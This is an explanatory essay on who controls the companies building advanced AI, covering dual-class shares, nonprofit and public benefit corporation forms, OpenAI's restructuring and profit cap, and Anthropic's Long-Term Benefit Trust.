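# Who should control the companies building superintelligent AI

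## What control of an AI company consists of, and who holds it now

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. A few companies are working towards it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are all American-owned, and DeepSeek in China. Control of such a company means the legal power to choose and remove its directors, and through them to decide what it builds and releases.

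In their documents, AI companies often state their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older and lower target than superintelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that did most paid jobs somewhat better than people would meet that definition, but could still fall well short of superintelligence. OpenAI's mission, set out in its founding documents, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Meta uses the higher target in its publicity. In a statement published with its first-quarter results, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026).

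In most industries, a change of control matters chiefly to investors, workers and customers. An owner who runs an airline badly loses passengers, and regulators can ground the planes. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that such remedies would come in time. A system more capable than its overseers might do irreversible harm, and whoever directed it might gain a power over rivals and governments that no company owner has had. Many people reject these predictions, but at least one developer has put a version of them in a legal filing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the document Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public.

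*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque observes that all three companies start from the idea that AI's effects on society are too important to leave to purely corporate incentives. But all three also need enormous sums to train and run their systems, and in Lévesque's judgment they end up putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict. If this is right, changing who controls a company would make little difference unless it also changed who pays for the work.

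### From votes to decisions

A share in a company usually gives its owner both a vote and a claim on money. The money comes as dividends, or as part of the price if someone buys the whole company. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers and amendments to the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules.

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest contracts and, in an AI company, can decide whether to release a new model. The chief executive runs the company day to day and has considerable influence over what the board learns, so the board may have less power in practice than the law gives it. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure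 Matters to AI Development*).

Lenders and suppliers have no vote, but they can limit what the people with votes can do. A lender can attach conditions to a loan, such as a limit on further borrowing, and demand repayment if the company breaks them. For AI developers, dependence on computing power matters more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to $417 billion in future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. On either figure, a new board that wanted to slow down would inherit the bills and need revenue from selling AI to pay them.

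Suppliers can be shareholders too. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own its stock, but Lichtenberg notes that their shares carry no votes. Any influence they have comes from contracts and from Anthropic's need for their chips. At OpenAI, the ties are through shares that individual directors and executives own in suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page that critics of the company published in October 2026, points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all own equity. A company's board may therefore include people who gain when a supplier does well, even if the supplier has no seat on the board.

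### How a holder of few shares can control a company

A company can issue several classes of stock with the same financial rights but different voting rights. A founder who keeps the class with more votes per share can sell most of the company without giving up control.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *s* of all shares and that each of these carries ten votes, while the public owns the rest at one vote each. The founder's portion of the votes is then

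10*s* / (10*s* + (1 − *s*)).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*s* is larger than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the founder's fraction of the shares. This is true when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. With 13.5% of the shares, the founder casts 61% of the votes. If the company also issues shares with no votes, the founder's percentage of the company can fall further without reducing the founder's share of the votes.

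Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, uses this method. Its ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Alphabet (2026) invites only holders of those two classes to vote at the annual meeting. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI. The proposal asks Alphabet's board to move to one vote per share within about seven years. Page and Brin have enough votes to defeat it if they vote together.

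Meta has the same two classes of shares. Open MIC, a group that organises shareholders of media and technology companies, reports that Zuckerberg owns 90% of the ten-vote shares. A similar proposal to Meta, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts his portion of all votes at more than 61%. Zuckerberg can therefore win a vote alone, which neither Google founder can do at Alphabet.

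A company can also attach the right to elect directors to one class of stock. SpaceX, the rocket company whose AI business is SpaceXAI, combines both methods. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American law requires before a first public sale of shares, describes Class B shares that carry ten votes each and whose holders elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, can choose that majority as long as he holds more than half of the Class B voting power, even if his share of the total vote falls below half.

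OpenAI has separated votes from money more completely. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the original nonprofit, which was renamed OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director, through a special class of stock called Class N. This stock appears in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI on the terms of the reorganisation. As long as the Foundation holds it, no one else can appoint directors, and with limited exceptions the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other stock that carries a vote on directors. The Foundation's right to dismiss directors is a little weaker because it is not exclusive, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition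 of former OpenAI employees, academics and other critics, points out.

Anthropic also has Class N stock, but at Anthropic this is the stock that cannot vote. Control comes from two other classes, which carry no claim on money. A trust owns one and uses it to elect most of the directors. The other is a single share with which the founders cast 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

DeepSeek shows that an owner can get the same result without classes of stock. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, traces the investment through the national company registry. Thirty-one outside investors, including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the investment arm of China Mobile, invested through a limited partnership that holds shares in DeepSeek. The general partner makes the partnership's decisions, and the limited partners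 share in the gains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99% of the firm that acts as general partner. The registry figures suggest that the partnership owns about 17% of DeepSeek, so Tencent, with just under a tenth of the partnership, has an interest of less than 2% in the company and no direct vote.

Such arrangements have become more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting rules may not have caused this gap, because founders of the most promising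 companies are best placed to insist on keeping their votes. Returns to investors are also weak evidence of how carefully a company handles a dangerous product.

Nasdaq treats a company as a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, and exempts it from some rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies in their filings, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use the exemptions.

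### Three legal forms

Share classes determine who chooses the directors, whose duties depend on the organisation's legal form. AI developers have used the nonprofit corporation, the public benefit corporation (PBC) and the ordinary business company.

The central idea is fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a director or trustee to act for someone else's benefit. American law divides it into loyalty, which forbids directors to put their own interests first, and care, which requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. Whom directors must serve depends on the type of organization. Directors of a nonprofit serve its purpose. The California Attorney General and OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the members of the public it exists to benefit. Directors of an ordinary company serve the company and its shareholders,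 and have wide freedom to judge what will be profitable in the long run. They may also adopt a mission. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but that gives nobody outside the company a claim on Alphabet's directors.

The PBC lies between these two. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. People disagree about how much the duty to balance requires. OpenAI says publicly that a PBC must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake. Not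 For Private Gain objected in May 2025, before OpenAI settled its final terms, that by default the form would create no enforceable duty to put the mission above all else. The critics read the general law better, because a director who balances these interests may sometimes give the mission less weight than profit. OpenAI's final terms make an exception for safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission.

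Shareholders with votes elect the directors of a PBC, as they do in an ordinary company, under the rules in its certificate. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Some nonprofits have voting members, but in many the sitting directors choose their own successors, so a board can keep its character for decades or drift from its purpose, and nobody can vote it out. OpenAI combines the two forms, with a nonprofit Foundation that is supposed to control a PBC. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the PBC's board.

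The forms differ most sharply on who can sue. For a nonprofit, it is mainly the attorney general, a state's chief law officer. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Fellow directors may also have a claim, but ordinary members of the public do not, even though the charity exists for their benefit. Shareholders of an ordinary company can bring a derivative suit, a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. For a PBC, Delaware restricts suits over the duty to balance to shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The threshold is much higher for a private company as large as OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so 2% was worth about $10 billion. People outside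 the company whose interests the directors must weigh cannot sue to enforce the duty.

In both an ordinary company and a PBC, profit belongs to the shareholders in proportion to their stock, and the PBC form doesn't limit how much they can make. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but has to spend it on its purpose. It can also own shares, which give it the same kind of financial interest as any other investor. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Almost everything the Foundation may eventually give away therefore depends on the commercial success of the company it oversees. OpenAI says this aligns long-term incentives, but it also gives the Foundation a financial reason to dislike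 delay.

### Who holds control in December 2026

This table lists who controls six leading developers. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have no public shareholders of their own, so their rows describe their parent companies.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling holder | Listing status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Private | OpenAI |
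| Anthropic | PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; founders cast 50.1% of votes on most other matters | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% of votes together | Nasdaq, through Alphabet | Alphabet; PRI |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, more than 61% of votes | Nasdaq | Meta; PRI |
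| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas company | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares that elect most directors | Public since June 2026, through SpaceX | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company | Liang Wenfeng, about 67% of the equity | Private | IT之家 |

Two of these entries changed in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic passed that record with $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In July, OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). These listings have not given the public control. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A stock that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

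Founders hold the decisive votes at four of the six developers, and a large share of them at Anthropic. Anthropic is the hardest to assign to a single controller. The trust elects the majority of its board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI is the only one of the six where an institution chooses the whole board and no founder holds a block of votes.

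No government appears in the third column. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion, but they did so as investors in the partnership and left the votes with Liang. A state does not need shares to direct a company on its territory, though, since it can pass laws, withhold licences or take the company over.

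People give four main answers to who should have control. Some would give it to a charity, because its directors have a duty to a public purpose and no shareholders to satisfy. Others prefer founders and appointed trustees, who understand the technology and can turn down a profitable release without being voted out for it. Defenders of the ordinary shareholder company would leave ownership to the market and rely on outside rules that bind every developer. A fourth group would end private control, either by giving control to a state or an international body or by stopping the work so that no one builds a superintelligence.

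## The case for control by a charity

People who want a charity to control an AI developer argue that investors' interests can conflict with safety. The safest course may be to delay a model, keep it from paying customers or help a rival finish first, and investors can lose money from any of these choices. Directors who answer to investors will find such choices hard to defend. A charity's directors need only show that the choice serves the charity's purpose, and an attorney general can take them to court if they neglect that purpose.

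Of the six leading developers, only OpenAI began as a charity, so most of the argument is about what OpenAI promised and whether it could lawfully withdraw those promises. The fullest statement of the case is the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), from which the coalition of critics takes its name. In April 2025, the letter's signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business.

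### What OpenAI promised between 2015 and 2019

OpenAI's founders worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the only major company openly trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the people who built it get startup-like pay.

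That December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Altman, Musk, Brockman, Amazon Web Services and other donors committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only $130.5 million in total donations, according to the open letter. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk testified he gave about $38 million.

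Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI owes its primary fiduciary duty to humanity. It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Directors of an ordinary company could hardly justify helping a rival in this way, but the directors of this charity could, because the charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it.

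The promise is loose, though, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safe enough to help, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A newer statement of OpenAI's principles omits the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) was still asking the company to confirm that it would keep the promise.

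By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, as a limited partnership (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees were limited partners, and the nonprofit was the general partner, which gave a charity control of the company. DeepSeek's founder uses the same arrangement to keep control himself. Every investor and employee of OpenAI LP signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

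OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he replied that it needed to write its own rules, including full control by the nonprofit and a limit on returns.

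The nonprofit was also supposed to keep control of AGI itself. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI, as Fortune (2019) reported. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". He gave this as a reason to trust the company, along with the limit on profits and the board's independent majority. OpenAI has since stopped reserving AGI for the nonprofit. Tyler Whitmer, who helped write the open letter, considers this the public's biggest loss from the later reorganisation, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

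### How the profit cap divided the money

OpenAI limited its first investors to 100 times the money they put in and expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I*, has a claim to a fraction *f* of the company's profits and has agreed to a multiple *m*. If the company eventually pays out total profits of *V*, then

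investor's return = the smaller of *fV* and *mI*

nonprofit's return from that stake = *fV* − *mI*, or nothing if this is negative.

In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment takes effect at $1 billion. The table uses this example and adds the assumption that the $10 million bought a claim to 1% of the profits.

| Total profits paid out | 1% share before the cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
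|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

Up to $100 billion, the cap doesn't change this investor's incentives. Beyond that, the investor gains nothing from further growth and so has no financial reason to press for a risky release that might produce it. Altman gave this as a motive for the cap in 2021, saying that OpenAI had been nervous about an incentive for unlimited profit. In a passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine later imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity.

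Some people thought a limit of 100 times was no limit at all. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that critics feared OpenAI would end up like any other AI startup. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk faced questions about his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with the nonprofit's promises. He answered, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026)). OpenAI grew fast enough for the cap to matter. A stake bought at a $3 billion valuation, if not diluted by later share issues, would have been worth 100 times its cost at the $300 billion valuation of early 2025.

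Microsoft agreed to a lower cap. Its planning documents from early 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion it invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). But GeekWire reported from the same trial that the figure was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases it would have more than doubled, to about $191 billion, so the cap would have restrained Microsoft less the longer AGI took to arrive.

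For the company as a whole, suppose that the caps of all investors and employees added up to $500 billion, and that they took every dollar until they reached that sum. With total profits of $10 trillion, they would receive $500 billion and the nonprofit $9.5 trillion. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025 and gave everyone ordinary shares, of which the Foundation then held 26%. With the same profits, that stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. The old terms are better for the charity when

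*V* − $500 billion > 0.26*V*,

which is true once total profits pass about $676 billion. Below that, on these assumptions, the charity does better with its shares.

The exchange therefore favoured the charity in moderate outcomes and investors in the enormous ones that OpenAI had designed the cap for. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* on the ground that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Which argument is more convincing depends mostly on how likely one thinks the enormous outcomes are, and OpenAI's leaders had long told the public to take those outcomes seriously.

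### The legal argument against giving up control

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed a structure that it said would leave the nonprofit well funded. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The open letter argued that the nonprofit had no power to agree to this, however much it received in return.

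The signatories began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which say its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to serve any person's private gain. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, and the purpose takes priority when the two conflict. Brockman had said the same in a 2019 interview: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Frazier notes that courts in both states may consider such statements when they interpret a company's articles, though the signatories add that Delaware courts do so only if the text is ambiguous. On this reading, OpenAI could not defend the change just by showing that it made the company more likely to build AGI first.

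In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is beyond the organisation's legal powers (*ultra vires*). Such an act is not binding even if directors with nothing to gain approve it.

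The signatories argued that control of OpenAI was itself an asset of this kind, and the most valuable one the nonprofit had. It let the charity decide how the company built AGI, whether to release it and who would benefit. They compared the nonprofit to the Hershey trust in Pennsylvania, a charity that wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale. In 2002 a Pennsylvania court found that even a premium for control would not make up for losing it, since few trusts could ever again hold such a position in a company of that size.

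The signatories argued that even if control was an asset, no price would justify selling it. The law requires a charity to use its assets for its own purpose, and grants for hospitals and schools, however useful, would not make AGI safe. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also pointed out that the nonprofit already had a large financial interest in the business. OpenAI's plan would convert that interest into shares, but it put no value on the control the nonprofit would lose.

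The signatories concluded from these steps that the transfer would exceed the nonprofit's powers and leave the attorneys general unable to enforce the mission in OpenAI's business.

The argument from OpenAI's purpose and from *Oberly* is strong, because it rests on the company's own articles and a decision by the highest court of the state where OpenAI is incorporated. The claim that no price could be enough is more open to doubt. The Hershey decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and, as Frazier says, OpenAI's purpose is broad enough to allow many kinds of activity and structure. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* gives the counterexample of a truly independent charity with $150 billion that campaigned for binding safety rules on every developer. Such a charity might do more for the mission than one that controlled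 a single company, which others could overtake.

The signatories conceded that money could buy some influence over AGI, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. Their view was more plausible when OpenAI was far ahead. In May 2025 OpenAI said that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but made less sense now that there were many. By the same reasoning, controlling any one developer is worth less than it was, though it still matters because a single company can cause great harm with a model that it should have held back.

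In a footnote, the signatories accept that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. Their complaint is that OpenAI promised more than this, took the benefits of being a charity and then tried to leave charitable control. Google and Meta never made such a promise, so charity law provides no way to bring them under a nonprofit's control.

OpenAI dropped its plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. So no court had to decide whether the signatories were right.

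### OpenAI's answer

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They were answering a different group of critics, the nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations whose *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) had accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. Their answer also bears on the open letter, because they had to explain what the charity owned.

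The lawyers said the nonprofit mainly owned a financial interest in the for-profit arm. It had transferred assets to that arm in 2019 in return for a capped stake, at a value set by independent appraisers, and the right to all profits above the caps. They argued that these interests had always served charitable purposes, so nobody had diverted anything. They also said a charity could properly control a business that made money for others, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser and has had commercial deals with Google and Yahoo.

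Mozilla shows that a charity can run a technology company, which the signatories of the open letter never denied. It is weaker evidence of what happens when outsiders have invested billions, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its subsidiary outright and no other shareholder stands to gain when the company puts profit first.

The lawyers mainly argued that control would not change hands. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and the PBC could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. This went well beyond what OpenAI had said in public. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) had complained that nobody knew whether the nonprofit could dismiss the directors at all.

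The coalition's deeper objection was that choosing directors gives the nonprofit less control than it had before. Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the business, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors manage the business themselves, and by default they have only a weaker duty to balance the mission with other interests, including profit. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

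OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged the duty to balance and said it would give investors accountability and a familiar kind of share, while the nonprofit kept OpenAI faithful to its mission. That does not answer the objection, because the nonprofit cannot order directors to ignore a legal duty. The coalition proposed writing the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The final terms did this only for safety and security decisions.

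### Whether a charity can pay for the work

Donations could not have paid for what OpenAI became. Its lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By early 2023, Microsoft alone had invested about a hundred times what the nonprofit ever raised from donors. In 2025, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. According to GeekWire, OpenAI also says that Musk, now the best-known defender of its nonprofit origins, agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure.

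This rules out a frontier developer that relies on donations, but not a charity that controls a company with outside investors. OpenAI set up that structure in 2019, and the open letter defends it. OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars and reached its $300 billion valuation while using this structure.

OpenAI replied that the arrangement had stopped working. Its lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because they could not get ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in the company's structure. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

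Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* says the lawyers' statement directly contradicts an earlier report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round may attract more money than it needs even after some investors decline. But if this one did, losing those investors did little harm. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed the open letter, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. That cap applied to the first investors, though, and later ones had lower caps.

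The signatories also thought that OpenAI had conflated investors' complaints about the profit caps, which were complicated and unfamiliar, with complaints about the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. Later events support this view. When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. Investors later accepted a company in which a charity appoints the whole board. By then the caps were gone and the charity's control had become less direct, so their acceptance is better evidence that they will tolerate such control than that they like it.

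Another of OpenAI's financial arguments was that a charity that falls behind loses its influence, and the lead passes to companies with no charitable mission. The signatories replied that OpenAI still had to prove that humanity would be better off if it developed the technology first. They doubted it, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests and had never given a safety team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. The clearest difference between OpenAI and its rivals was its legal duty to put humanity first, which it proposed to give up to keep its lead. If the fear was that China would win, they added, OpenAI could help another American developer, much as its charter already promised.

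Winning the race to build AGI has no charitable value unless the winner behaves differently from how its rivals would have. Still, some influence depends on having one of the leading models. A charity that controlled the sixth-best model could set a good example, but it would have little say over how the first AGI was built.

### Whether a charity's board is strong enough

The reports of hurried tests and broken promises are also a problem for the signatories, because the reported events all happened while a charity was in control. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole of OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

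OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board had come out of its brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 stronger than ever. Within months it had added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline. But a former employee told Obsolete that Altman's loyalists held a supermajority and that the idea that they could check him was "a joke". One unnamed person's opinion is weak evidence, and a list of new policies is not much better, since it doesn't show how the directors would vote when a decision was expensive.

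The signatories asked the attorneys general to strengthen the board as well as halt the plan. They observed that the existing safeguards had failed to stop management from trying to remove those same safeguards, and argued that when a charity breaks its commitments, the remedy is to enforce them. They wanted a majority of directors to have no personal interest in the business, and any director who had compromised the decision on restructuring to be removed. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, enough expertise to recognise a departure from the mission, and prompt answers from management.

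That is a fair answer to people who would abolish the charity because its directors were weak, but they were weak partly because of the business they oversaw. OpenAI had thousands of employees, many of whom owned equity and could leave for a competitor, and it needed new money every year. Any charity that controlled a leading developer would be under similar pressure, even if it chose better directors.

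Oversight of the charity's board is also a problem. The attorneys general of California and Delaware act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, all of humanity, but only voters in those two states elect them. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account. He would replace their role with a federal charter for frontier developers, under which a single authority, such as Congress, would review and approve each company's structure. A charity could still control a chartered company and would have a better-funded supervisor, but Congress could also approve a structure without a charity.

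## The case for control by founders and appointed trustees

Some people share the fear that investors will push an AI developer towards unsafe choices but do not want a charity to control the company. They would sell investors a share of the profits but keep the votes for people who care about safety and understand the technology, so that the company could raise money and still refuse investors' demands. Founders also hold the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, but Anthropic has gone further in citing safety as the reason for this arrangement. A trust whose members own no Anthropic stock also elects most of its directors, a check that the other companies lack.

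### Why Anthropic keeps votes from investors

The lawyers who designed the trust explained its origins in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They wrote that Anthropic's founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful and acknowledged that little so far limited the companies developing it. If the law does not restrain a developer, much depends on who controls the company.

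A company that wants to influence how people build the most capable systems probably has to build some itself, which costs more than donors will give. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Investors can supply that much, but in an ordinary company they get votes in return.

Becoming a PBC solves only part of this problem, because shareholders can still replace the directors with people who prefer profit. Anthropic created the trust to address this weakness. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to "fine-tune our corporate governance" for the challenges and opportunities of transformative AI. In its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic says the trust should help ensure that the company is "managed in a manner that responsibly balances its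 goals".

Anthropic gives a more personal reason for the founders' votes. It told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Two people familiar with the plan said the extra votes would help to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

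The listing showed that investors will accept these terms. Zinner reports that, alongside the record public offering, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of stock with no vote on general matters. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that investors would not put enough money into a company with an unusual structure. But Anthropic doesn't cap what its investors can earn, so its success suggests that OpenAI's investors objected more to the cap on their returns than to their lack of control.

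A well-funded company can also afford to delay releasing a model. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in the October filing, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales after fees and expenses. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. On these figures, Anthropic could hold back a profitable model for some months and still pay its suppliers. A pause of many years would be harder to fund, because most of the $900 billion in commitments falls due later and Anthropic will need revenue to pay it.

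### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The trust owns the only share of Class T stock. The share has no vote on general matters and no expiry date, but it gives the trust the right to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, the trustees could choose only some of the directors, and that number was to grow over time into a majority. They have had the right to choose four directors since February 2026, according to Zinner.

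Anthropic says the trustees should be financially disinterested and bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five positions were filled when the company listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and government adviser on defence and technology, joined in October. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

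None of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its members could probably tell if a chief executive was hiding something from the board, but it's less clear that they could judge whether a model was safe to release. They would therefore depend on advice, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the company they oversee.

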